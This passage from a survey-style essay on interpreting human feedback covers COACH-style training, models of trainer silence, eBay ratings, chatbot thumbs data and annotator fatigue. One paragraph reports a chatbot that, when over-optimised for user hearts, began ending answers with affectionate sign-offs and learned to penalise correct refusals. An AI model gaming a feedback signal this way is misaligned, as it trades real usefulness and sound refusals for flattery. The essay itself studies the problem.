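In the researchers' example, an agent can go right and earn 10 at once, or go left and earn 4 at once and another 10 a step later. Going left is better only if 4 + 10γ is more than 10, so γ must be above 0.6. If the task has a γ of 0.5, going right is better, but a COACH agent trained with reward feedback will still prefer to go left.

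According to the paper's abstract, COACH can behave suboptimally under all three types of feedback. In the detailed argument, however, COACH reaches a poor policy only under reward and policy feedback, and should converge under advantage feedback, as MacGlashan and colleagues had argued. The criticism therefore matters most when trainers don't give the advantage feedback that COACH is designed for.

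Shah and colleagues propose a repaired version called episodic COACH, or E-COACH. It multiplies the update at step *t* of each episode (one attempt at the task) by γ*ᵗ*. It also applies each rating to every earlier action in the episode, whereas COACH gives older actions less and less credit. The researchers prove that E-COACH converges under all three types of feedback, although like many such algorithms it may stop at a local optimum.

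E-COACH can learn from policy feedback, where praise for a correct action stays at 1, or from advantage feedback, where praise shrinks to zero as the agent improves. This is useful because a developer usually can't know in advance how a trainer will give feedback. But the proofs assume that the trainer applies one rule consistently, so they don't cover a trainer who becomes careless or changes rules partway through.

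### Cutting back rewards on purpose

Animal trainers have long reduced rewards deliberately. A dog learning a command may get a treat every time at first, then every few times, and eventually only now and then. Behaviour analysts call this thinning the reinforcement schedule. Teachers do something similar when they praise a child for reading a first word but not for every word a year later.

MacGlashan and colleagues cite Raymond Miltenberger's textbook on behaviour modification for the practice of gradually reducing praise for a good action as the learner adopts it. In an earlier version of their paper, they explain that this gives trainers less work and removes the need for separate periods of training and use. The TurtleBot's trainer deliberately tapered praise for much the same reason, to concentrate on the behaviours that still needed work.

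A fall in feedback can be a sign of a skilled trainer. But trainers don't need a plan to give policy-dependent feedback, which changes with the agent's current behaviour. A satisfied trainer who gets used to good behaviour will also praise it less.

Textbooks have to teach animal trainers to thin rewards, so we can't assume that museum visitors or paid raters do it. Thinning also predicts a different pattern from the advantage function. A dog trainer may give the same treat less and less often, so the rate of feedback falls but its magnitude doesn't. Under the advantage function, ratings get weaker before the trainer stops giving them.

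### What later studies add

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) combined COACH with a neural network. The resulting agent, Deep COACH, learned to walk to a gold block or patrol the edges of a room in the video game Minecraft, with fewer than 100 ratings and 10 to 15 minutes of training. Feedback fell as the agent improved, a pattern the researchers describe as policy-dependent.

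Most of the early feedback in the gold-block task was criticism, and trainers never gave much praise. Feedback could therefore have fallen just because the agent made mistakes less often, without any change in the trainers' standards.

The decline probably doesn't reflect exhaustion either. Late in the patrol task, feedback rose again as the trainers corrected lapses, and it almost stopped once the agent was patrolling properly. However, the two trainers co-wrote the paper and knew how the algorithm worked, so untrained users might behave differently.

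Deep COACH also loses one of COACH's main benefits, because the agent keeps learning when the trainer is silent. The agent stores past stretches of behaviour with their ratings and trains on them repeatedly. Arumugam and colleagues attribute some of the agent's lapses to these updates. The updates correct for changes in how likely the agent is to take an action, but not for changes in what the trainer would now think of it. In the example with three actions, early praise for the mediocre action could keep making the agent return to it long after the trainer would have started to criticise it.

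*Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics based on Simulations* (2022) found a similar decline when trainers gave corrections, which indicate how an action should change. People without experience guided a simulated robot arm towards a ball, and their feedback rate kept falling as the arm's performance improved. They said the work was fairly easy and didn't require constant concentration, which is some evidence against fatigue. But here too, fewer errors could explain the decline even if the trainers' standard didn't change.

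More recent methods often assume that old feedback can go out of date. *CueLearner* (2025) trains a model on feedback given relative to the agent's current action, then uses the model to refine the agent's behaviour. It can also collect new feedback on the refined actions and retrain the model, which makes sense because a correction such as "further left" may be wrong once the agent has moved left.

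Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, looked for changing standards in live ratings from 50 people. Each person rated an agent for 5 minutes in a bowling game and 10 minutes in each of two search games. The researchers found that very similar stretches of behaviour could get very different ratings at different times, especially in the search games. They suggest that people reward exploration early and later expect the agent to head for its goal.

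Rising standards are a plausible explanation, but Ji and Chen's plots don't establish it, because lapses of attention would also produce different ratings for similar behaviour. If standards were rising, later ratings should usually be lower, whereas careless errors could go either way. Ji and Chen report that the ratings differ, but not whether they change in a consistent direction.

Their solution doesn't depend on the answer to this question. It compares the ratings of ten consecutive stretches of behaviour, a window of about five seconds. If a trainer's standards shift slowly, they will be nearly the same for all ten, so the comparisons should still be valid. In all three games, agents trained this way did better than agents trained on the raw ratings when the feedback came from the 15 people who had scored highest on cognitive tests. With feedback from all 50, they did slightly worse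 in one of the search games, which suggests that short windows can't make up for poor ratings.

Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, let the rating scale change during training. Early on, when most behaviour is poor, their system uses several categories to distinguish bad attempts from worse ones. As the agent improves, it merges these into a single "low quality" category and adds new categories for better behaviour. They link this to research on how people adjust their internal standards over time. Their mathematical guarantees, though, assume that the rater has one fixed view of what is good and applies it without error.

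Their system also asks for feedback less often as training goes on. This lowers the number of ratings even if the rater would happily have continued. Anyone studying fatigue in such data should count only the times the system asked for a rating as opportunities to give one.

These newer studies mostly build changing standards into their methods without testing where the changes come from. None of them repeats the dog experiment over a longer session. A review from August 2026, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, still cites the 2017 paper as showing that feedback is policy-dependent.

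Policy-dependent feedback relies on what the trainer believes the agent usually does, and that belief may be wrong. For example, a trainer who sees a few lucky successes may stop praising a behaviour before the agent has learned it. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) notes that researchers have paid less attention to whether users can tell if their feedback improved the policy.

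## What a rater's silence means

COACH and the museum study's TAMER agent learn nothing from a trainer's silence. Other methods record silence as a zero, halfway between praise at +1 and criticism at −1. In *Learning Something from Nothing*, Loftin, Peng and colleagues ask what an agent should do with a zero. It could stick with the action because zero is better than −1, or try something else because zero is worse than +1.

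What silence means depends on the trainer's habits. It means disapproval if the trainer praises every good move, but approval if the trainer only ever complains.

### A model of silence

Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, describe a trainer's feedback strategy with three numbers:

- **ε** is the error rate, the probability that the trainer misjudges an action.
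- **μ⁺** is the probability that the trainer stays silent after an action that seems correct.
- **μ⁻** is the probability that the trainer stays silent after an action that seems wrong.

The trainer first judges the action and then decides whether to respond. After a correct action, the trainer may see that it is correct and say nothing, or mistake it for a wrong one and say nothing. Adding the probabilities of these two cases gives the probability of silence after a correct action, which is the first formula below. The same reasoning for a wrong action gives the second.

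P(silence | correct) = (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻

P(silence | wrong) = εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻

The probability of silence after a right action minus the probability after a wrong one is (1 − 2ε)(μ⁺ − μ⁻), where ε is the probability that the trainer misjudges an action, and μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the probabilities that the trainer stays silent after judging an action right or wrong. If μ⁺ and μ⁻ are equal, the difference is zero and silence carries no information. Errors also shrink the difference, and if the trainer judges at random (ε = 0.5), silence carries no information whatever the trainer's strategy.

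The model leaves out the strength of a rating. Loftin and colleagues doubted that a stronger rating reliably means a better action, since it could also reflect the trainer's frustration or their view of the agent's overall performance.

### Learning from silence

The researchers built two algorithms on this model. SABL (Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning) must be given the trainer's strategy in advance. For each situation, it stores the probability that each possible action is the one the trainer wants. After the trainer responds or stays silent, SABL multiplies each action's probability by how likely that reaction would be if that action were the right one, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

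Suppose a virtual dog can run in four directions and each has a 25% chance of being correct. Its trainer misjudges 10% of actions, ignores 10% of those that seem correct and ignores 90% of those that seem wrong. By the formulas above, the chance of silence is 0.18 after a correct action and 0.82 after a wrong one. If the dog runs left and the trainer does nothing, the probability that left is correct drops from 25% to about 7%, and the other three directions rise to about 31% each. If the trainer instead ignored 90% of actions that seem correct and 10% of those that seem wrong, the same silence would raise the probability for left to about 60%.

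Developers rarely know a trainer's strategy beforehand, so the second algorithm, I-SABL (Inferring SABL), estimates it during training. Where rewards and punishments have already made the right action fairly clear, I-SABL can check how often the trainer stayed silent after right and wrong actions, and use this to interpret silences elsewhere. It uses its current estimate of the right actions to work out which strategies are plausible, then uses those strategies to improve the estimate, and repeats until the estimate stops changing.

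In each situation, I-SABL chooses the action with the highest value of

α × (rewards − punishments) + β × silences

The weight α is positive, while β is negative for a trainer who mostly ignores mistakes and positive for one who mostly ignores correct actions. If I-SABL assigned probability 1 to the strategy of the dog trainer above, each silence would count about 70% as much as a punishment.

### Which strategies people use

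Loftin and colleagues tested the algorithms in online studies where people taught a virtual dog to chase rats out of a field. A rat appeared every two seconds at one of 12 positions, and the dog ran towards one of the four edges of the screen. Participants could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing, and they ended each session themselves.

The researchers classified each session by whether the trainer had responded to more than half of the correct actions and more than half of the mistakes. In the first two studies, which used volunteers, they found:

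| Strategy | Response to correct actions | Response to mistakes | Training sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Usually | Usually | 93 |
| Reward-focused | Usually | Rarely | 125 |
| Punishment-focused | Rarely | Usually | 6 |
| Inactive | Rarely | Rarely | 3 |

These counts are of sessions. *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, by Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, labels the same counts as participants, but only 105 people contributed to them.

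The large share of reward-focused sessions partly reflects who took part. The researchers recruited some volunteers from dog-training forums, and dog trainers often use plenty of treats and little punishment. In the first study, people with more dog-training experience were more likely to be reward-focused. In the first three tasks on Mechanical Turk, where the researchers did not seek out dog trainers, only 59 of 519 sessions (11%) were reward-focused and 446 (86%) were balanced. These figures exclude sessions in which the agent learned less than half of the task.

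Silence most clearly signals approval when a trainer focuses on punishment, but punishment-focused sessions were rare in both groups, with 6 among the volunteers and 4 in those three Mechanical Turk tasks. This weakens the case for reading silence as approval. However, the classification covers whole sessions, so a trainer who praises a lot at first and only corrects mistakes later could still count as balanced.

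### Whether it helps

The first volunteer study compared SABL with two simpler algorithms, one that ignored silence, like TAMER, and one that counted it as zero, like Cobot. SABL learned the whole task in 53% of sessions, against 17% and 19% for the others. Its advantage must have come from how it used explicit rewards and punishments, because it had been set up for a balanced trainer, which meant that silences did not affect what it learned.

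The second study is a better test, because it compared SABL with I-SABL. I-SABL learned the whole task in 50% of sessions and SABL in 23%, a significant difference (p < 0.01). The two took about equally long to get half or three quarters of the task right, and I-SABL did better only after that, possibly because it first needs enough explicit feedback to work out the trainer's strategy. About three quarters of the sessions were reward-focused, though, and I-SABL has the most to gain in those, since a trainer who responds to nearly everything leaves few silences to learn from.

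Loftin and colleagues also simulated an agent that had to work out which of 192 possible behaviours a trainer wanted. The table gives the average number of steps this took.

| Simulated trainer | SABL, correct strategy | I-SABL | SABL, assuming balanced | SABL, opposite strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 47 | 44 | 47 | – |
| Reward-focused | 65 | 69 | 153 | Usually failed |
| Punishment-focused | 51 | 76 | 191 | Usually failed |

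Ignoring silence made learning slower, but misreading it usually prevented the agent from learning the right behaviour. If an agent wrongly assumes its trainer only punishes, it treats silence after a mistake as approval.

With a trainer specified as punishment-focused, SABL needed only about 11 explicit responses, because it could also learn from the trainer's silences. These are best-case results, since the simulated trainers followed the researchers' model exactly and misjudged only 5% of actions.

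### The same silence from three trainers

Bayes' rule shows how much the trainer's strategy matters in the running example, where the agent gets 90 of 100 late actions right and the trainer is silent 60 times:

P(correct | silence) = P(silence | correct) × P(correct) / P(silence)

P(correct) is 0.9 and P(silence) is 0.6 for all three trainers. They differ only in which actions they ignore. If none of them misjudges an action, the results are:

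| Trainer | Silent after correct actions | Silent after mistakes | Chance that an ignored action was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tired | 54 of 90 | 6 of 10 | 54/60 = 0.90 |
| Satisfied | 58 of 90 | 2 of 10 | 58/60 ≈ 0.97 |
| Rewards only | 50 of 90 | 10 of 10 | 50/60 ≈ 0.83 |

The tired trainer's silence is not evidence either way, so the chance that the action was correct stays at 0.90. The satisfied trainer's silence is evidence that the action was correct, while silence from the trainer who only gives rewards is evidence that it was wrong.

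Even so, most of the actions the rewards-only trainer ignores are correct, because the agent rarely makes mistakes by this stage. An agent that treated each silence as proof of a mistake would be wrong five times out of six. The probabilities look close together for the same reason, but the number of mistakes among the 60 silences ranges from 2 to 10.

Under the four categories used by Loftin and colleagues, the tired trainer and the rewards-only trainer would both count as inactive, because each responds to fewer than half of the correct actions and fewer than half of the mistakes. They can be distinguished by how often each stays silent after correct actions and after mistakes, but only if someone knows which actions were correct.

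### When the strategy changes

Both algorithms assume that μ⁺ and μ⁻ stay the same throughout training. To test this, Loftin and colleagues split each session in half and classified the trainer's strategy in each half. In the first volunteer study, the strategy stayed the same in 122 of 144 sessions (85%). The most common change, in 10 sessions, was from reward-focused to balanced.

This is weaker support for a constant strategy than it seems, because the sessions lasted only a few minutes on average and the categories are broad. A trainer who went from ignoring 5% of correct actions to ignoring 45% would have stayed in the same category.

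Some participants described deliberately changing their approach. One began by rewarding every correct response and ignoring mistakes, but once the dog had improved, "implemented random reward for correct responses". This person's silence meant at first that the dog had made a mistake, but later it could mean very little. Another ignored mistakes while the dog was new to the task and punished them afterwards, so silence initially suggested a mistake and later suggested a correct response. Loftin and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not cover such changes, though they think it could be extended.

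When the silence rate changes, an algorithm can get even the direction of the evidence wrong. Suppose the rewards-only trainer initially responded to 80% of all actions, right or wrong.

| Stage | Silent after correct actions | Silent after mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 10 of 50 (20%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |
| Late | 50 of 90 (56%) | 10 of 10 (100%) |
| Both together | 60 of 140 (43%) | 20 of 60 (33%) |

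Silence meant nothing early in the session and indicated a mistake later. Over the whole session, though, it was more common after correct actions, so an algorithm that fitted a single strategy would wrongly take it as mild approval.

The tired trainer's silence can also look like approval. If this trainer also began by ignoring 20% of all actions, then over all stages combined it ignored 46% of correct actions and 27% of mistakes, even though it ignored both at the same rate within each stage. The gap appears because most late actions are correct and most late actions get no response. This can happen whenever the agent improves while its trainer responds less, whatever the reason.

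### Telling teachers what silence means

A developer could tell trainers what their silence will mean instead of inferring it. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues tried this in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, with 26 volunteers who rated videos of Pac-Man. The character paused after each move, and the volunteers could press one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. On average, they stayed silent 30% of the time.

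Everyone first rated two videos with no guidance about silence. Half were then told that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake. They were asked to press "bad" whenever it could have done better, and "correct" only if they were sure it had taken the best action. The other half were told that silence would mean Pac-Man could have done better. They were asked to press "correct" when it was doing reasonably well, and "bad" only for serious mistakes. Both groups then rated mirror images of the same two videos, so that they judged the same moves again without recognising them.

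The researchers used the ratings to train agents by policy shaping, a method that treats each rating as evidence about whether an action is good. If *d* is the number of positive ratings minus the number of negative ones, the probability that the action is good is

*C*ᵈ / (*C*ᵈ + (1 − *C*)ᵈ)

Here *C* is the assumed reliability of the teacher, which the researchers set at 0.7. One positive rating gives a probability of 0.7, and two give about 0.84. The agent combined these probabilities with what it learned from playing the game. The table shows its average score over 1,000 games on each of two boards.

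| Source of ratings | Board 2 | Board 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
| People, no guidance about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence means good | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence means bad | 459 | 410 |

People did better than the simulated teacher, which was based on only one way to win and criticised other good moves. Telling people that silence meant "good" removed most or all of that advantage, while telling them it meant "bad" made little difference.

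Tiredness is an unlikely explanation for the drop. Both groups got the new instructions last, when they had been rating for longest, but only one did much worse. The wording may be to blame, because that group had to criticise any move that could have been better and so may have marked down many good ones. The instructions changed both the standard for each key and the meaning of silence, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two changes. Each group also had only 13 teachers. The paper's margins of error are narrow because the agent was trained 30 times on each person's ratings, which doesn't make up for the small number of people.

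Cederborg and colleagues then kept the ratings fixed and changed only how the agent interpreted silence. Agents learned better when silence counted as good, both with ratings from people given no guidance and with ratings from people who had been told that silence would mean "bad".

Treating silence as good may have helped even if the teachers didn't mean it as approval, because the moves in the videos were better than random. For that reason, when the researchers set aside everyone's ratings, marking every move as good worked significantly better than marking every move as bad. As with the rewards-only trainer, an ignored action may well be good simply because most actions are.

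### Silent buyers

The same problem arises outside agent training. On eBay, buyers and sellers can rate each other after a sale, but many don't. In *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback*, Dellarocas and Wood (2006) studied 51,062 rare-coin auctions held in 2002. Buyers left a comment after 68% of them, and 99% of those comments were positive.

To estimate how the silent buyers felt, Dellarocas and Wood used the fact that both sides could comment. They sorted the auctions into 25 patterns, according to what each side said, if anything, and who commented first. They then looked for the satisfaction rates and reporting habits that best explained how often each pattern occurred. In their most detailed model, an estimated 78.9% of buyers were satisfied, 20.4% were mildly dissatisfied and 0.7% were very dissatisfied.

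Their figures also allow a rough estimate of how many silent buyers were satisfied. Buyers were satisfied in 78.9% of sales and left positive comments after 67.1%. If only satisfied buyers left positive comments, then in the remaining 11.8% of sales the buyer was satisfied but silent. Since 32.2% of buyers left no comment, only about 37% of the silent ones were satisfied, so silence on eBay usually meant that the buyer was not. This assumes that buyers who commented were honest, and nobody asked the silent ones directly.

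Raters may stay silent partly because a seller could retaliate. Dellarocas and Wood found that a negative comment made the other side more likely to leave one in return. They also found that mildly dissatisfied traders were more likely to keep quiet if their partner had already praised them.

The economists Nosko and Tadelis proposed a seller rating that takes silence into account. It divides a seller's positive ratings by all transactions, not just the rated ones, according to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school. Two sellers might each have 99 positive ratings and one negative, which is 99% positive by the usual measure. If one had 120 transactions and the other 150, their new scores would be 82.5% and 66%.

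This measure separates sellers who look identical on the usual one, but it counts every silent buyer against the seller. It would give the coin auctions an overall score of 67%, although Dellarocas and Wood estimate that 79% of buyers were satisfied. The usual measure gives 99%, which is even further from that estimate.

Silence can also mean that a purchase went as expected. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, model eBay buyers as more likely to leave a rating when the purchase has taught them something about the seller. They also allow for bias in which experiences people report. They still find that 25 transactions are enough to identify a seller's type with more than 95% accuracy, so ratings remain useful even though biased silence makes them harder to interpret.

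### Silent users of chat assistants

Ratings are much rarer in chat products than on eBay. The rates reported earlier were 0.6% and 0.1%, and in *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings* (2026), customers voluntarily rated 537 of 8,880 customer service conversations (6%). The researchers had a language model estimate each customer's satisfaction from the transcript. Its estimates correlated at about 0.65 with customers' own ratings, but the researchers could check this only for customers who gave one.

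The few people who do rate are probably not typical. *Who's in Charge?* warns that Claude's users may be more likely to rate answers that were notably helpful or notably bad. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, also argue that most ratings come from people with strong feelings, and far more often from those for whom something went wrong. In one deployed system they cite from their own earlier filing, 34% of ratings were positive, although an estimated 83% of answers were good. If users rated honestly, these figures imply that they were about nine times as likely to rate a bad answer as a good one.

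In that system, silent users were happier than those who gave ratings, the reverse of what happened on eBay. This may be partly because a chatbot can't retaliate with a bad review. But most ratings of Claude were positive, so a low share of thumbs-up isn't common to all chatbots.

Users who ignore the thumbs buttons may still say what they think in their messages. In the logs of Google's coding assistant, *Reading Between the Lines* found negative sentiment in about 7% of users' messages and positive sentiment in about 1%. That is more than 13 times as many signals as the buttons gave. The researchers suggest that negative sentiment is more common because people have to explain a problem to get a better answer, while a good answer often needs no reply.

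Satisfied users may also just leave. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) gives this as the reason why only 1.25% of users' messages contained positive feedback. It could also help explain why *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that later messages in a conversation often contain negative feedback. If people stop writing once they get what they want, many of those still writing after ten messages won't have gotten it, even if nobody's mood has changed.

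Treating silence as a negative label, as Han and colleagues did, can teach a model to penalise good responses. They found that hearts on Meta's chatbot clustered in certain kinds of conversation, such as emotional bonding with the AI and personal writing, and that people often used them to say goodbye. Users seldom gave a heart when the chatbot refused a request, even when it was right to refuse, so the model that predicted hearts sometimes penalised these refusals. When the researchers optimised too strongly for hearts, the chatbot began ending its answers with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

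A user's next action can help explain their silence, but researchers disagree about how to read it. In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (Chen, Gul and colleagues, 2024), people described abstract shapes for a model to select over several turns. The model later labelled its own actions in these conversations based on what people said next. Its instructions listed simply moving on as a possible sign of positive feedback. After six rounds of training on these labels, its success rate rose from 31% to 82%. The labels also drew on explicit approval and corrections, so the result doesn't show how much moving on contributed.

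Kongsilp, by contrast, does not treat moving on without comment as clear approval or disapproval. Both choices are reasonable in their settings. In the shapes game, a player can win only if every selection is right, so the player has little reason to move on from a wrong one. In an ordinary chat, people can move on because they have given up.

Counting clicks can't settle what silence means. Let *q* be the share of good answers, and let *r*⁺ and *r*⁻ be the chances that a user rates a good or a bad answer. If ratings are honest, a log gives two figures:

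thumbs-up per answer = *q* × *r*⁺

thumbs-down per answer = (1 − *q*) × *r*⁻

The shares of answers that get a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down don't determine how many answers were good, because users may rate good and bad answers at different rates. Suppose 1% of answers get a thumbs-up and 1% get a thumbs-down. The log would look the same if half the answers were good and users rated 2% of both the good and the bad ones, or if 90% were good and users rated about 1.1% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones.

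Morandi and Viswanathan ran into this problem when they tested statistical corrections on simulated ratings. Without outside information about how often users respond, their estimates of quality were wrong by 22 to 33 percentage points. With rough information, the error fell to between 4 and 13 points. They write that a company can get this information from its own feedback channel, partly by comparing thumbs-down and thumbs-up counts. But as the equations show, that comparison also depends on how good the answers are, so a company needs other evidence about the users who stay silent.

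## Fatigue in long annotation jobs

Workers in paid labelling jobs usually can't withhold feedback, so if they tire, it must show in their answers, their speed or when they quit. Some of these jobs last for months, so they should be a good place to look for fatigue.

### Two accounts of declining attention

Vigilance is the ability to keep watching for something over a long period. Psychologists call its decline with time on a task the vigilance decrement. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) describes the classic experiments. In the 1940s, N. H. Mackworth asked Royal Air Force observers to watch a clock hand for two hours and spot when it jumped two positions instead of one. Their performance dropped after half an hour.

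Researchers still disagree about why this happens. Some think attention is a limited supply that runs down with use and that only rest can restore. Others think capacity stays the same but people gradually withdraw effort, because concentrating on a dull task means giving up other things, such as daydreaming or looking at a phone, which become more appealing the longer the task goes on. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), introducing a collection of new research in *Advances in vigilance research*, write that no single theory so far fully explains the decline.

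A recent experiment supports the second account. In *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026) had 595 students watch characters flash on a screen and press a key whenever they saw a zero. The task lasted nine minutes, with ten-second pauses between its five blocks. During the pauses, about half the students saw how accurate they had just been, and the rest saw only a countdown.

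The researchers measured how well each student could tell zeros from other characters:

*d′* = *z*(share of zeros detected) − *z*(share of other characters mistaken for zeros)

The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, and someone who presses the key at random has a *d′* of 0. *d′* fell by 0.17 per block without feedback but by only 0.03 with it. Both groups had the same amount of rest, so if a supply of attention had been running out, seeing a percentage on a screen should not have restored it.

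Nine minutes is short, though, even if these students had already done seven other tasks in the same session. People may still be able to try harder after nine minutes but not after eight hours.

The second account makes fatigue harder to distinguish from choice. A worker who stops reading carefully after hours of labelling because the pay no longer seems worth the effort still counts as fatigued, like the bored trainer discussed earlier. But that worker could do the job properly and has, in a way, decided not to. This isn't a feedback strategy either, because the decision may not be conscious and isn't meant to tell the people who use the labels anything. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a worker is unable or unwilling to label carefully, but the difference matters in practice because rest should help an exhausted worker, while an unmotivated one may need a reason to care.

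### Nine million annotations

The largest study of long annotation jobs found almost no decline. In *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016) analysed about nine million annotations that Amazon Mechanical Turk workers had made for a collection of labelled images. Each worker did one or more of three jobs: describing parts of an image in short phrases, writing questions and answers about images, or checking whether other people's questions and answers were right. The description job ran for nine months and the other two for three.

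The analysis covers workers who completed at least 100 tasks, which took roughly five to seven hours in total. For the two writing jobs, an annotation counted as correct if a majority of other workers judged it true. For the checking job, a vote counted as correct if it matched the majority.

| Job | Workers with at least 100 tasks | Their share of all annotations | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
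|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image descriptions | 657 of 2,674 | 94.5% | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Questions and answers | 128 of 2,179 | 70.5% | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking | 177 of 3,913 | 66.3% | 88.1% | 89.0% |

Workers' time per check also fell from 4.5 seconds to under 3.4 with no loss of accuracy, which suggests they sped up more from practice than from carelessness.

Quality was so stable that the researchers could predict it early. Among workers who wrote questions and answers for at least 200 tasks, average accuracy on the first five tasks predicted accuracy on the last tenth of their tasks with an average error of 3.4 percentage points. Guessing the group average for everyone gave an error of 6.9 points.

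Quality could still be stable for strategic reasons, since workers might learn how good their work has to be and then do just enough to get paid, which is known as satisficing. To test this, Hata and colleagues hired 1,134 workers to check image descriptions and randomly varied the standard for accepting their work. Each task contained 58 descriptions, three of which were attention checks with known answers. A worker's rating was the percentage of the last 30 attention checks they answered correctly. One group needed a rating of 96% and the other only 70%, and half of each group could see their rating.

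The standard made no significant difference to quality (p = 0.45). Average ratings were between 93.3% and 95.2% in all four conditions. People who could see that 70% was enough still averaged 93.6%, although they could have got eight of every 30 checks wrong without rejection.

The standard did change who stayed. Of the 267 people who faced the 96% threshold and could see their rating, 200 stopped working once they fell below it. With the 70% threshold on display, almost everyone who fell below it carried on, and many brought their rating back above 96%. So workers seem to have responded to the higher threshold by leaving rather than trying harder.

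The quality comparison included only people who had done more than five tasks. Weak workers tended to leave the strict group, so those who remained should have done better work on average even without extra effort. The small gap between the groups is therefore good evidence that the threshold did not make people more careful.

It is weaker evidence of how careful they were in the first place, because the attention checks were deliberately obvious. In one, workers had to say whether "a very tall sailboat" described a picture of a woman in a white dress. A worker could pass every check like this while rushing the descriptions that needed thought.

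### What a flat line can hide

Hata and colleagues plotted each worker's accuracy against the percentage of that worker's "lifetime" on the job, from the first task to the last. The halfway point is the 50th task for someone who did 100 tasks and the 2,500th for someone who did 5,000. This scale lets researchers compare people who did very different amounts of work, but it hides any effect that appears after a fixed number of hours.

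Averaging accuracy over each tenth of a worker's lifetime can also hide fatigue within a day. Suppose a worker starts every morning at 98% accuracy, declines steadily to 90% by evening and recovers overnight. If the job lasts 40 days, each tenth covers four whole days and averages 94%, so the graph would be flat even though the worker got tired every day. The study therefore shows that people don't wear out over weeks or months, but it shows much less about how their accuracy changes within a day.

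The lifetime scale helps in one respect, because it lines up everyone's last tasks. If people usually got much worse before they quit, the curves should dip at the end. The average for image descriptions does fall, by only 1.3 points, but this means errors rose by more than half, from 2.1% to 3.4% of descriptions.

Accuracy scores can miss withdrawn effort, because a description that fits almost any picture still counts as correct. Hata and colleagues therefore also measured how varied the writing was, as the share of two-word sequences that a worker did not repeat across two consecutive tasks. This share fell from 82.4% to 78.4% for descriptions and from 60.7% to 54.0% for questions. Most people changed little, but about 7% of the workers writing descriptions and 2% of those writing questions fell back on the same stock sentences for image after image. Their accuracy stayed high, but their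 work was much less useful.

Practice can hide fatigue too, because a worker may learn the job and tire of it at the same time, and the two effects may cancel out. Räbiger, Saygın and Spiliopoulou (2018) had to account for both in *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?*, which used tweets labelled by 44 students. Computer models trained on easy tweets did better than models trained on hard ones, but mostly when the labels came from each student's second 25 tweets. The researchers suspect that beginners' mistakes hid the difference in the first 25. They also discarded all labels after each student's 50th tweet to avoid the effects of fatigue. That was sensible for their purposes, but it assumes fatigue begins at a point that nobody had measured.

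The analysis leaves out workers who did fewer than 100 tasks, which excludes about three quarters of those who wrote image descriptions and about 95% of workers in each of the other two jobs. Anyone who tired quickly and quit after 20 tasks is therefore missing from the results. For image descriptions, this hardly affects the finished dataset, because the people who stayed wrote nearly all of it. In the other two jobs, around a third of the annotations came from workers outside the analysis.

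Other crowdsourcing projects lose many of their workers almost at once. In one task reported by *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), a work on using crowds to fight misinformation, only 302 of 2,742 participants (11%) finished. Another 375 failed the quality checks, and 2,065 (75%) quit, nearly all of them at the first statement they had to judge. In a similar project, *The Many Dimensions of Truthfulness* (2021), 52% of 681 workers abandoned the task, about half of them after the opening questionnaire and before judging anything.

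Fatigue can't explain departures this early. When *Exploring Microtask Crowdsourcing as a Means of Fault Localization* (2016) asked people why they had given up looking for errors in computer code, 69 of the 106 who answered said the task was too difficult. Only 11 said it was too long and 7 too boring. Many people seem to look at a job, decide it doesn't suit them and leave.

Early departures still distort any later study of fatigue, because the people who remain find the work easy or pleasant. In *The Many Dimensions of Truthfulness*, the vast majority of workers who left comments at the end had enjoyed the task and wanted more like it, but only workers who finished could leave those comments. *The impact of task abandonment in crowdsourcing* (Han, Roitero and colleagues, 2021) points out that employers normally receive judgements only from workers who chose and completed the task.

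### Three students and a falling score

A much smaller study, *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, found a steep decline. It followed three students who labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of South Africa and Botswana, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. After a short training round, they worked through seven batches of about 500 tweets between March and May.

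Nobody knew the correct labels, so the researchers tracked agreement between the students. They used a version of kappa, a score that subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (*P* − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*)

Here *P* is the share of paired judgements that agree and *k* is the number of labels. Kappa is 0 for random labelling and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.92 in the first batch, 0.82 in the fourth, 0.64 in the fifth and 0.60 in the seventh. With five labels, the drop from 0.92 to 0.60 means that agreement fell from about 94% to 68%.

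This looks like fatigue, and so do the longer runs of identical labels. Harder tweets don't seem to be the cause, at least by the two measures the researchers tried. Agreement was about the same for long and short tweets, and it was also about the same whether or not a language detector confidently identified the tweet as Setswana.

But tired students rushing doesn't easily explain the fall in agreement. The typical time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 by the sixth batch. Most of that speed-up came between the first and second batches, when agreement was still high, and speed had levelled off by the time agreement collapsed in the fifth. The students also spent about as long on tweets they agreed on as on tweets they didn't.

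The best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three students had labelled a tweet.

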